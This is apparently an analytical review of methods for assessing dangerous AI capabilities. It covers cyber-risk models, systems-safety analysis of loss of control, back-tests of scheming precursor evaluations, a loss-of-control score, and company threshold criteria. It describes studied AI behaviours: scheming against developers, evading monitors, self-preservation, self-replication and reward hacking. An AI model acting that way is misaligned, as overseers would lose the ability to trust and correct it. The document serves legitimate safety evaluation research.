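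Even these calculations assume that a model can't skip a milestone or find another route, and that, whatever has happened earlier, it never does better in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points. The tests don't check either assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which all attempts succeed or fail because of one hidden cause, such as whether the model knows a particular fact. The chance of passing two milestones is then the same as the chance of passing one, so multiplying the two chances gives the wrong answer.

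### From attack steps to yearly damage

The risk from a model depends on its chance of completing an attack, how many people attempt the attack, how often they try, and what happens when they succeed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, sets out a way to estimate all of these. The method is a form of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Analysts trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate how likely each sequence is, and weight it by the harm it would cause.

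Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model of an attack has four factors:

Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Because the factors multiply, the expected damage would be about five times as high if AI raised each of them by half. A test of hacking skill mainly helps estimate the third factor, so it could miss most of that increase.

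The team estimated an attack's chance of success from its steps. It took these from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as gaining access, moving through a network and stealing data. A tactic went into a model only if failing at it would stop the attack. Experts estimated the chance of success at each tactic for an attacker who had succeeded at the previous one, which is the conditional probability that the chain formula requires. If a tactic could work in several ways, the model combined them as "or" links, unless the attacker had time for only one, in which case it treated them as a choice.

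The team put all of this into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a range of possible values that depend on the quantities feeding into it. Scores on two tests of hacking ability are at the top. Cybench contains 40 practice challenges, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team ranked each test's tasks by difficulty and measured a model's ability by the hardest one it could solve.

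Nobody has data on how many more ransomware attacks will succeed when a model can solve the next task on such a list, so the team asked 43 cybersecurity specialists for estimates, and nine agreed to take part. They considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies by an organised criminal group. For each factor and each level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Each expert gave about 50 such sets of estimates. They then discussed their disagreements and estimated everything again.

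This was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Finally, a computer simulation combined the estimates. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Drawing all the values from one expert matters because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the rest. The result is a range of possible values for yearly damage rather than one number.

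### What the models found, and how uncertain they are

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was in amateur phishing. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The estimated risk was considerably higher still for an AI that could solve every task in the two tests. The "best AI" in these estimates is now well out of date, since it predates the first AI to complete any of AISI's simulated network attacks.

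In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimates went down. The imaginary experts argued that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the original estimates without AI had wide ranges with a long tail of high values, and Claude often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Cutting off the tail lowers the average even if the typical value stays the same, so the fall may reflect how Claude gives estimates more than how AI affects attackers.

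The small-company ransomware scenario is the only one with both human estimates and simulated ones from Claude. Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compounded, so the human estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one. If the same thing happened in the other eight scenarios, their results are too low, but there are no human estimates to check them against.

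The human experts' answers were also uneven. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should generally have been less confident, but some were as confident as the rest. The average of the human results was above the 75th percentile of the simulated outcomes, so a small share of very bad outcomes accounted for much of the expected damage. An average like that can change a lot if one expert revises a worst-case estimate.

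Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers for decisions. They offer the results as illustrations of what such models could do, and think that comparisons between risks are more useful than the totals. They also note that the models leave out new defences that companies might adopt and assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards, both of which could make the risk look too large. The models also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which makes the risk look too small. Neither test measures the ability to deceive people, although the models found the largest relative effect for phishing.

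The warning is justified, but the exercise is still useful. Nobody can check a company's claim that a risk is "low", whereas these models record every assumption in a form that a critic can change. If an expert thinks the number of attackers will triple, anyone can enter that number and see how the estimate changes. The simulation can't make weak estimates stronger, though. The SaferAI methodology paper acknowledges that high confidence in an overall conclusion usually requires very high confidence in each part of the argument. Murray and colleagues believe that ranges and simulation allow confident conclusions anyway. That is true only if the ranges reflect the real uncertainty and no important path is missing, and the simulation can't test either condition.

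### Accidents in which nothing fails

Some safety engineers object to calculating risk from a chain of steps. They think accidents in complex systems often come from how parts interact, so an analyst who looks for the link that breaks will miss them. Their best-known alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem, in which someone gives instructions to a process, receives information about it and adjusts.

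An analyst begins by listing the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and how each controller finds out what is happening. The analyst then asks when each instruction would be unsafe, for example because it came too late, and finally works out how that could happen. The method produces a list of scenarios and requirements, but no probability.

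Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied this approach to AI. They argue that control can fail even when every component behaves as its designers intended. For each part of a control loop, they list the ways AI could weaken it, and they try out this framework on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They cover a simple system with a clear controller and leave more complicated arrangements, such as groups of AI agents, for later work. They don't address whether a company should train or release a more capable model.

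Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined a more immediate case, an AI agent that writes code inside the company that built it. They first considered SaferAI's approach and concluded that it fails at every stage when applied to loss of control. There is no established list of steps like MITRE ATT&CK, no catastrophic case has occurred that could be used to estimate a starting rate, and tests of models' inclinations are too immature to supply the numbers. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI is an author of both this paper and the cyber risk models.

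One of their concerns is delay. Suppose an agent makes a harmful change to the company's code that does irreversible damage in ten minutes. A monitor correctly flags the change after 30 minutes, and an engineer responds at once. Every safeguard has worked, but the damage is already done, and an estimate based on how often the monitor misses harmful changes would not include it.

Carlucci and colleagues also compared companies' published safety frameworks and related documents with what a complete system of control would need, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail but are vaguer about who is responsible for the rules behind them. For example, they name someone who can allow a model's use before an audit is complete, but nobody with the matching power to restrict it. The researchers describe how safeguards can weaken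 through routine work, without any single failure, as people adapt to deadlines and get used to trusting the agent.

These findings concern a generic company that the researchers reconstructed from public documents, so a gap on paper may not exist in practice. Different analysts would also draw the system differently and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues present their method as an addition to tests of models, which is reasonable because a diagram of who supervises an agent can't show whether the agent can write a harmful change.

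### The case for estimating anyway

Supporters of probabilistic risk assessment accept much of this criticism. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) agree that the traditional version often focuses on component failures, and that modern AI can't easily be divided into parts with known failure rates. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

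They respond by adapting the method. Assessors start from what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm, including effects that spread from one part of society to another. They then place the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, which may span a factor of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every choice. When there is no history to draw on, an exact figure such as 3.7 per cent would imply more precision than the evidence supports. But bands don't help with a path that nobody thought of, which is the main worry of the systems-safety engineers.

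STPA has the opposite weakness, since it finds gaps in a company's controls without estimating how likely or serious each one is. A company that learns of 50 gaps needs at least a rough idea of both to decide which to fix first. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) therefore class STPA as a tool for finding scenarios, and treat estimating their likelihood as a separate step that should follow. They also criticise existing estimates for neglecting how the probability of one event depends on another, which a diagram of interactions could help to correct.

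The estimates are probably more trustworthy for some dangers than for others. Criminals have carried out ransomware attacks for years, the steps are familiar, and comparing the model's estimates with the actual number of victims will eventually expose errors. None of this is true of loss of control, so a list of dangerous interactions is likely to be more useful than a probability for now.

Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates of risk with fixed requirements that a system has to meet however unlikely an accident seems. They would like the same for AI. Engineers can guarantee that a reactor meets such requirements because they designed its parts and know how they work, but developers of current AI models don't understand their models this well, so they have only estimates for the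 most severe risks.

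## Whether component tests predict the whole capability

Every estimate built from component tests assumes that their results are informative about the whole capability. If a test of the whole capability or a close simulation of it exists, evaluators can back-test this assumption. They run both kinds of test on the same models and check whether the component results would have predicted the results on the whole.

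### A back-test of scheming precursors

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examines whether the organisation's early tests of component skills would have predicted the results of its later tests of scheming itself. In May 2024 its staff built tests of two skills that they regarded as necessary for scheming: reasoning about oneself, and keeping track of what other people know. They used the results in their assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They published the tests of scheming itself that December.

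In one self-reasoning task, the model has to write an email containing a certain word, but a filter blocks that word in everything it writes, so it has to notice the filter and deal with it. In a task about other people's knowledge, the model has to order supplies for a party where the user will learn their baby's sex, without revealing it beforehand. In the scheming tests, the model receives a goal and then discovers that its developers or users want something else. The testers watch whether it deceives those people or works against them. Each test has an easy version with detailed hints, a medium version with fewer, and a hard version with few or none. The team ran each test 100 times on each of 22 models.

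To see whether the warning would have come in time, the team tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty. Each pair sets a rule, such as that no model scores above 0.1 on scheming until it averages at least 0.3 on the precursors. A miss is a model that passes the scheming threshold while still below the precursor threshold. A false alarm is a model that passes the precursor threshold but schemes little. Misses matter more because they leave a danger undetected, while a false alarm leads to some unnecessary caution.

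Some pairs produced few misses, but often for trivial reasons, such as a scheming threshold as high as 0.85. Many of the pairs that would have been useful in practice produced misses. Apollo Research judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions. Precursor scores also predicted each model's scheming score poorly. The easy versions were somewhat useful, while the hard ones were neutral or misleading.

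The team thinks it made the hard precursors too hard. Many depend on a single odd insight. For example, a model rarely has reason to suspect that something is altering its output, so even very capable models often score zero because they don't check. A zero on such a test is almost no evidence that a model can't scheme.

The scheming tests had a different problem. They partly measured propensity, so a model that could scheme but wasn't inclined to would get a low score. This fits how the two sets of scores correlated with general ability, which the team took from a public index of model intelligence. The correlation coefficient, r, is 0 when two scores have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly. It was 0.82 for the precursors and 0.41 for scheming, and the second figure was not statistically significant. Squaring r shows that general ability accounted for about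 two thirds of the variation in precursor scores and about a sixth of the variation in scheming scores.

Propensity can explain the false alarms but not the misses. A model that schemes evidently has the skills scheming requires, so if it failed the precursor tests, either the tests demanded more than scheming does or they measured a skill that scheming doesn't require. The problems with the hard versions suggest that overly demanding tests at least partly explain the misses.

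Apollo Research advises evaluators to try to build a test of the target capability itself before they settle for testing a precursor. This is good advice for scheming, which a model can attempt in a simulated office without harming anyone, but it helps less with biological weapons. The organisation describes the work as a research note, less rigorous than a paper, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from one small set of tests.

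### A score for loss of control

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, got a much more encouraging result. They divide loss of control into three factors, much as METR divides its evidence into means, motive and opportunity:

- Misaligned motive covers five tendencies: curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).
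- Harm-enabling capability covers autonomous work, hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- Monitoring evasion covers five aspects, ranging from recognising oversight to interfering with it.

That makes 13 aspects, which the team measured with 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. One sycophancy task records how soon a model abandons a correct answer when the user keeps objecting. One autonomy task has the model fix real software bugs. The team averaged the tasks within each aspect and the aspects within each factor, then multiplied:

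Loss-of-control score = motive × capability × monitoring evasion

The 13 models in the study scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores are not probabilities, because a model that got 0.5 on every factor would score 0.125 whatever its real chance of escaping control.

The researchers then simulated the outcome they wanted to predict. They wrote 400 cases, made up of 20 scenarios with 20 versions each that differ only in surface details. In one scenario, an agent short of computer memory can either reduce its own program's memory use or shut down a competing program. A case counts as a failure only if the agent takes the harmful action and a monitor, OpenAI's older model GPT-4.1, doesn't catch it.

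Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, which accounts for 71 per cent of the variation. Across individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for 32 per cent. The score therefore predicts which models fail often much better than it predicts which scenarios a given model will fail in. An evaluator deciding which safeguard to build needs the prediction about scenarios more.

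Huang and colleagues also tested whether changing some of the components changed the outcome. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B against the three motive aspects on which it had scored worst, and its failure rate fell from 32 to 25 per cent. Training against all five aspects reduced the rate no further and damaged the model's general performance more. When they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion this model was best at, the rate fell to 22 per cent. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation that the components matter. But it involved only one model, and the training may have reduced failures by making the model better behaved in general, rather than through those three aspects.

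### Why the two results differ

Both studies are small. If the 13 models were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of them belong to the same Qwen family, so the real uncertainty is greater. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a small sample can mislead. Among the first seven models it tested, those better at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks themselves, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

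The two teams also built their targets differently. Apollo Research published its scheming tests seven months after it designed the precursors. Huang and colleagues built the scenarios from the same 13 aspects as the score. Each scenario combines one aspect from each factor, and for the scenario-level comparison they calculated the score from those same three aspects. Some of the component tasks also require a model to complete a risky task without a monitor catching it, which is almost the definition of failure in the scenarios. Part of the correlation is therefore probably just due to similar tests giving similar results. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect between tests by different authors. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the strongest remaining correlation, 0.72, was between two tests of compliance with harmful requests.

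The loss-of-control score also differs in that it includes propensity. Apollo Research tried to predict a mixture of capability and propensity from capability alone, whereas Huang and colleagues had measures of both. Propensity seems to matter a great deal in their scenarios, since GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite having a similar capability score. The scenarios also push the models towards misbehaving. In one published example, the agent has explicit instructions to keep a file that it should have destroyed. A model that follows such instructions will do badly even if it has no goals of its own.

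More capable models do better on most tests, so a precursor can appear to predict a target when both only reflect general ability. Based on Apollo's figures, if general ability were the only link between the precursors and scheming, their correlation would be roughly 0.82 × 0.41 = 0.34, and the precursors would account for about 11 per cent of the variation in scheming. A precursor test has to account for more than that to be worth building, because anyone can look up a model's general score for free.

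Huang and colleagues don't report how well general ability alone would have predicted their failure rates. They argue that it can't fully explain them, because the strongest models' failure rates didn't follow their order of capability. But the study deliberately included an older, much smaller model for contrast, which widened the range of ability, and a wider range makes correlations look stronger.

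General ability can also affect different outcomes in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues combined two tests of knowledge into one score. Models with higher scores did better at customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). After adjusting for knowledge, they found no further relationship between three agent-safety tests and success at the customer service tasks, but their sample was large enough to detect only a strong one.

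The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Measuring skills alone gave poor warning of a behaviour that also depends on inclination, while measuring skills and inclinations together predicted behaviour well in closely related simulations. Neither team predicted how later models would behave, which an early warning has to do.

### One ability or many?

Researchers use factor analysis, a technique psychologists developed for intelligence tests, to look for a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that would explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. If one factor explains nearly all the variation in scores, then tests of planning, coding and scientific knowledge largely measure the same thing.

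Models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten tests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests in its collection, and the median was still 0.68 for tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

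Other researchers have counted more factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three, for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight in a set of 60 models. The count depends partly on the tests used and partly on the rule for deciding whether to keep an extra factor. The *ADELE technical blog* links the conflicting counts to test collections that cover too few kinds of ability, and notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set for people.

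Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied this question using 12 tests and 96 versions of recent models. Four of the tests imitate paid work or the use of software tools, and Zhu checked whether those four formed a factor of their own. They did not, because only one factor passed a rule fixed in advance. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance that the tests shared.

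Zhu then hid one work-like test at a time and tried to predict the models' scores on it from the other 11 tests. A simple average of the others accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent. The improvement was statistically clear with the linear methods that fitted best, but it reversed with another family of methods. So the separate abilities add only a little predictive power to a general score.

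Part of the general factor may just reflect the passage of time. It closely followed release dates in Zhu's data, and removing the trend over time lowered its share from 74.5 to about 60 per cent, although the uncertainty was wide enough to include no change. Epoch AI similarly warns about comparing models from very different years. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 model, so the tests all look closely related. An evaluator who wants to know whether two current models differ in some dangerous skill should compare models of about the same age.

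### What shared ability means for component tests

The reason test scores correlate matters more than how strongly they correlate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability makes a model better at every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

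The post offers a little evidence for the contingent world. Besides the general dimension, which captured about half the variance, the analysis found a weak second dimension that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents and comparatively poor at vision and mathematics, and most of them were versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit apparently didn't carry over fully to advanced mathematics.

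In a deep world, a general score would give nearly as good a warning as any specialised precursor, so evaluators could save most of their money. In a contingent world, a company could train a model that is far better at one dangerous skill than its general score would predict, even if the score had predicted that skill well for years. Nobody knows which world is closer to the real one, so separate tests are a useful precaution. They will usually add little to a general score, but they can catch the rare model with a dangerous skill that its score would miss.

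If a model passes tests of planning, tool use and coding, the results aren't three independent signs of danger, because a single improvement in general ability could have produced all three. A strong correlation between two skills also doesn't show that one is a prerequisite for the other, since they can improve together in every model on the market without either requiring the other. Most of these analyses use ordinary capability tests, so they provide little evidence about propensity.

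Component tests can predict a whole capability very well when that capability is harmless. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) wanted a cheap substitute for four expensive tests of AI agents, most of which involve fixing or testing software. They picked a small set of questions from 19 quick tests of skills such as planning, following instructions and calling tools. They then left out one of their 14 models at a time and predicted its results on the expensive tests. The average error was under 4 per cent, and the predictions identified the better of two models about 85 per cent of the time. The questions cost less than a hundredth as much to run as the expensive tests.

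That is close to what Open Philanthropy hoped for when it asked for cheap tests that could show when to run expensive ones. But the method selects questions on which other models' results have matched their results on the target. For a dangerous capability, evaluators may have no target results, or mostly zeros if most models have failed completely. They then have to choose components by reasoning about what the capability requires, as Apollo Research did.

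### What a fair test would need

In a more convincing back-test, one team would write the component tests and commit to thresholds, and another would write the test of the whole capability without using the same list of components. They would then run both on models released after the tests were finished. If those models crossed the first team's thresholds before they could do the whole task, the component tests would have given a real early warning.

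The researchers would need to measure capability and propensity separately for the target, so that a prediction isn't counted as wrong when a model can do something but won't. They would also have to report how much the component tests improve on simpler predictors, such as general ability and release date. Without that comparison, even a useless predictor can look good. Wang and colleagues calculated that answering "unsafe" to every question on one safety test would earn a better headline score than 5 of the 21 models they tested.

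*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes an intermediate step for dangers that nobody can test in full. Researchers would first show that their substitute task predicts performance on similar safe tasks, for example by accounting for at least 25 per cent of the variation in new data. The step is sensible, but the threshold looks low because a plain average of other tests accounted for 77 per cent in Zhu's work. A more meaningful requirement would be that the substitute task improves on predictions from general ability alone.

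The small number of models is harder to fix. With 22 models, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.76, so the precursor could be a nearly worthless predictor or a very good one. There are few leading models, and those from the same company tend to be similar. Evaluators would probably learn more from testing the same precursors against several targets than from adding a few older models.

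Even a successful back-test would show only that one test predicts another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists linking test results to real-world behaviour as an unsolved problem, partly because real tasks have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure.

### How good the evidence on each component is

A component test can also fail to predict the whole capability because it doesn't measure the component it is meant to measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies for this problem. The studies covered eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for an AI system to seek power and escape control. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all.

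Three of the researchers rated each assessment for three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the study measured the property it claimed to, rather than, say, memory of the training data. Content validity is whether it covered the whole property. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the test. The possible ratings were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority view counted. The researchers then applied a fixed rule:

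1. If any of the three ratings is "insufficient", the study's evidence is speculative.
2. If at least two are "reasonable" and none is "insufficient", the property is highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on which way the study's results point.
3. Otherwise, it is weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

The researchers judged each property by looking at all its studies together. A "highly" judgement required at least one study at that level and no credible study pointing the other way. When credible studies were about evenly split, the property counted as speculative. They also checked how the judgements would change if the raters had been stricter or more lenient.

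| Property | Assessments | Judgement | With stricter or more lenient ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals independently) | 2 weakly for, 1 speculative | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 weakly for, 1 weakly against | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits training but isn't the intended one) | 1 weakly for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
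| Persuasion | 2 weakly for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training reward) | 2 weakly for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 weakly for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 2 weakly for, 1 speculative, 2 weakly against, 1 highly against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
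| Strategic deception | 4 weakly for, 2 speculative, 1 weakly against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious limitations, not that the risk is small. They don't combine the eight judgements into one estimate, because nobody has shown how the properties interact or that together they would be enough for loss of control.

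The summary partly reflects the rating scale. The raters chose the middle option 79 per cent of the time, and under the rule, three middle ratings always produce a "weakly" judgement. Of the 25 assessments, 20 received that judgement. The raters were unanimous on 60 per cent of the ratings, and at least two of them agreed on all but one of the rest. The researchers favoured influential studies, which probably tilted the collection towards striking positive results, so a choice of sceptical papers is unlikely to explain the weak evidence.

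A firmer finding is that no study got a "reasonable" rating for external validity. Most of the deception studies, for example, prompted or strongly steered the model towards deceiving someone, which is weak evidence about what it would do unprompted. Better methods might not fully solve this because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, a realistic enough test of the most dangerous properties might be irresponsible to run. They also left out the standard check of whether a test agrees with an established measure of the same thing, because no such measure exists for these properties. For the same reason, the tests can't be back-tested against real losses of control.

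The models in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the judgement on situational awareness is out of date. The strongest study in the collection found that models of the time failed tests of situational awareness. METR has since observed situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, and Huang and colleagues found an average score of 0.71 out of 1 across their 13 models. Uuk and colleagues expected this kind of change and describe their judgements as a baseline for monitoring, not an upper limit on the risk.

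The two studies of autonomous replication disagree, possibly because one tested the components separately. That team tested many subtasks and concluded that models fell short of what replication would require. The other team tested fewer but more complete scenarios and reported that models could copy themselves. Neither team showed a model sustaining itself through all the obstacles it would meet outside a laboratory, such as obtaining money and computing power, so it remains unclear whether the subtasks were too hard or the scenarios too easy.

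## Choosing which capabilities to test first

Evaluators have to decide which target capabilities are worth testing for, and then which components of each to test first. Several companies have published their criteria for choosing target capabilities. A little probability theory is useful for deciding the order in which to test the components.

### Criteria for choosing a target

When Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looked at the capability thresholds that companies had published, he found that none came with an explanation of how the company had arrived at it. He calls these thresholds tripwires and proposes five criteria for a good one:

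1. A plausible threat model connects the capability to harm to society, beyond the risks that society already faces.
2. Keeping the risk low could require safeguards that are hard to build.
3. Without those safeguards, the damage could be very high. He looked for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a very demanding test.
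5. The capability might appear relatively soon.

The second criterion matters because early warning is most useful when a safeguard takes years to prepare, such as protecting a model from theft by a foreign intelligence service. A developer can add a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as the risk seems at all likely, without waiting for a test result.

Karnofsky used the criteria to draw up six tripwires, each an ability that a future model might have:

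- advising a non-expert well enough to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state to develop such weapons at least as well as a team of top experts could in 2023
- raising such a state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable, unknown software flaws
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
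- doing the work of a leading AI company's main research teams at a similar cost, or greatly accelerating AI progress in some other way

He offered the list to start a discussion, and not every item clearly meets his own criteria. He thought the case for very high damage was weaker for the two hacking tripwires, and that the damage from persuasion was hard to quantify. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which matters because tripwires determine when such companies have to take costly precautions. His judgement about timing has held up well. Within two years, OpenAI had rated a model "Critical" for hacking, and Anthropic had said it met a similar threshold for AI research.

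Meta (2025) published a shorter set of criteria, which apply to outcomes rather than capabilities. An outcome has to meet all four:

- Plausible: Meta can identify a causal route to it and simulate at least one scenario along that route.
- Catastrophic: it would do devastating harm on a large scale.
- Net new: nobody can currently bring it about at that scale, at that cost or with those skills.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

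OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses almost the same four criteria and credits Meta in a footnote. It also requires a danger to be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for harm. Its threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These criteria may soon change. OpenAI said in August that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

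Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, keeps all four criteria but rewords "net new". In 2025, Meta compared a new model's effects with what people could do with existing tools and resources, which could include AI models already on the market. A series of models, each slightly more helpful than the last, might never have counted as net new. Meta now leaves general-purpose AI out of the comparison. OpenAI avoids the same problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

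### What the criteria leave out

Karnofsky left out fraud because he expected banks to improve their detection after the first incidents, before the total damage became very large. Meta includes it, listing large-scale financial loss or casualties from automated scams and extortion as one of its catastrophic outcomes. The criteria evidently leave a lot to judgement, since this choice is hard to reconcile with Meta's own fourth criterion. Scams usually harm one victim at a time and give banks and police a chance to react.

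Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or are partly reversible, and handles them through other safety processes. Karnofsky's list leaves out general abilities, such as planning, coordination and evading oversight, that could help AI systems carry out large operations together. He considered them possible later additions, and thought that tests of AI research could partly cover them because long research projects require many of the same abilities.

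All three sets of criteria favour dangers that someone already knows how to test. This is practical, but a danger may be missing from a list because it is hard to measure rather than because it is unlikely. OpenAI partly deals with this by keeping a second list of "Research Categories", which it studies without setting full thresholds for them. This list includes working for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming on tests, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

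The most disputed omission was persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its framework in April 2025. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, rejects this reasoning and points out that the earlier framework had a "Critical" level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. The commentator also asked o3, an OpenAI model, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

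The recommendation is sensible, although a model's opinion is weak evidence. A research category would have committed OpenAI to working on a measure of persuasion without claiming to have one already. Other parts of the rewrite drew mixed reactions. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised its clearer risk categories and attention to emerging threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, calls the new version clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate", especially for the risk that models act against their developers' intentions.

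European rules leave companies less freedom to choose. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, and requires them to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. One of these is loss of control, which the Code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note that a systemic risk must have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. They therefore doubt that the definition covers small failures, such as an agent that buys something without asking. In its text on loss of control, the Code also mentions capabilities to look for, including self-replication and automated AI research, and behaviours, including power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed.

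OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written to meet the Code and a Californian law, covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its bar for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, is much lower than the one in OpenAI's own framework. Persuasion is therefore back on one of OpenAI's lists, but the company calls its approach exploratory and has set no risk levels for it. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

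All four lists cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. They differ on the rest:

| Risk | Karnofsky, 2024 | Meta, 2026 | OpenAI's own framework, 2025 | OpenAI's framework for regulators, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale fraud | Left out | Included | Not listed | Not listed |
| Persuasion | Included | Not listed | Removed | Included, without risk levels |
| Automated AI research | Included | Included under loss of control | Included | Included under loss of control |
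| Nuclear weapons | Not listed | Not listed | Research only | Included |
| Evading oversight | Possible later addition | Included under loss of control | Research only | Included under loss of control |

### Which part to test first

Once evaluators have chosen a target, they have to decide where to start. Suppose a threat requires a model to have two abilities, and evaluators think a new model is 90 per cent likely to have the first and 20 per cent likely to have the second. If the two are independent, the probability that the model has both is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 per cent. These numbers are illustrative. Assume for now that the tests are perfectly accurate:

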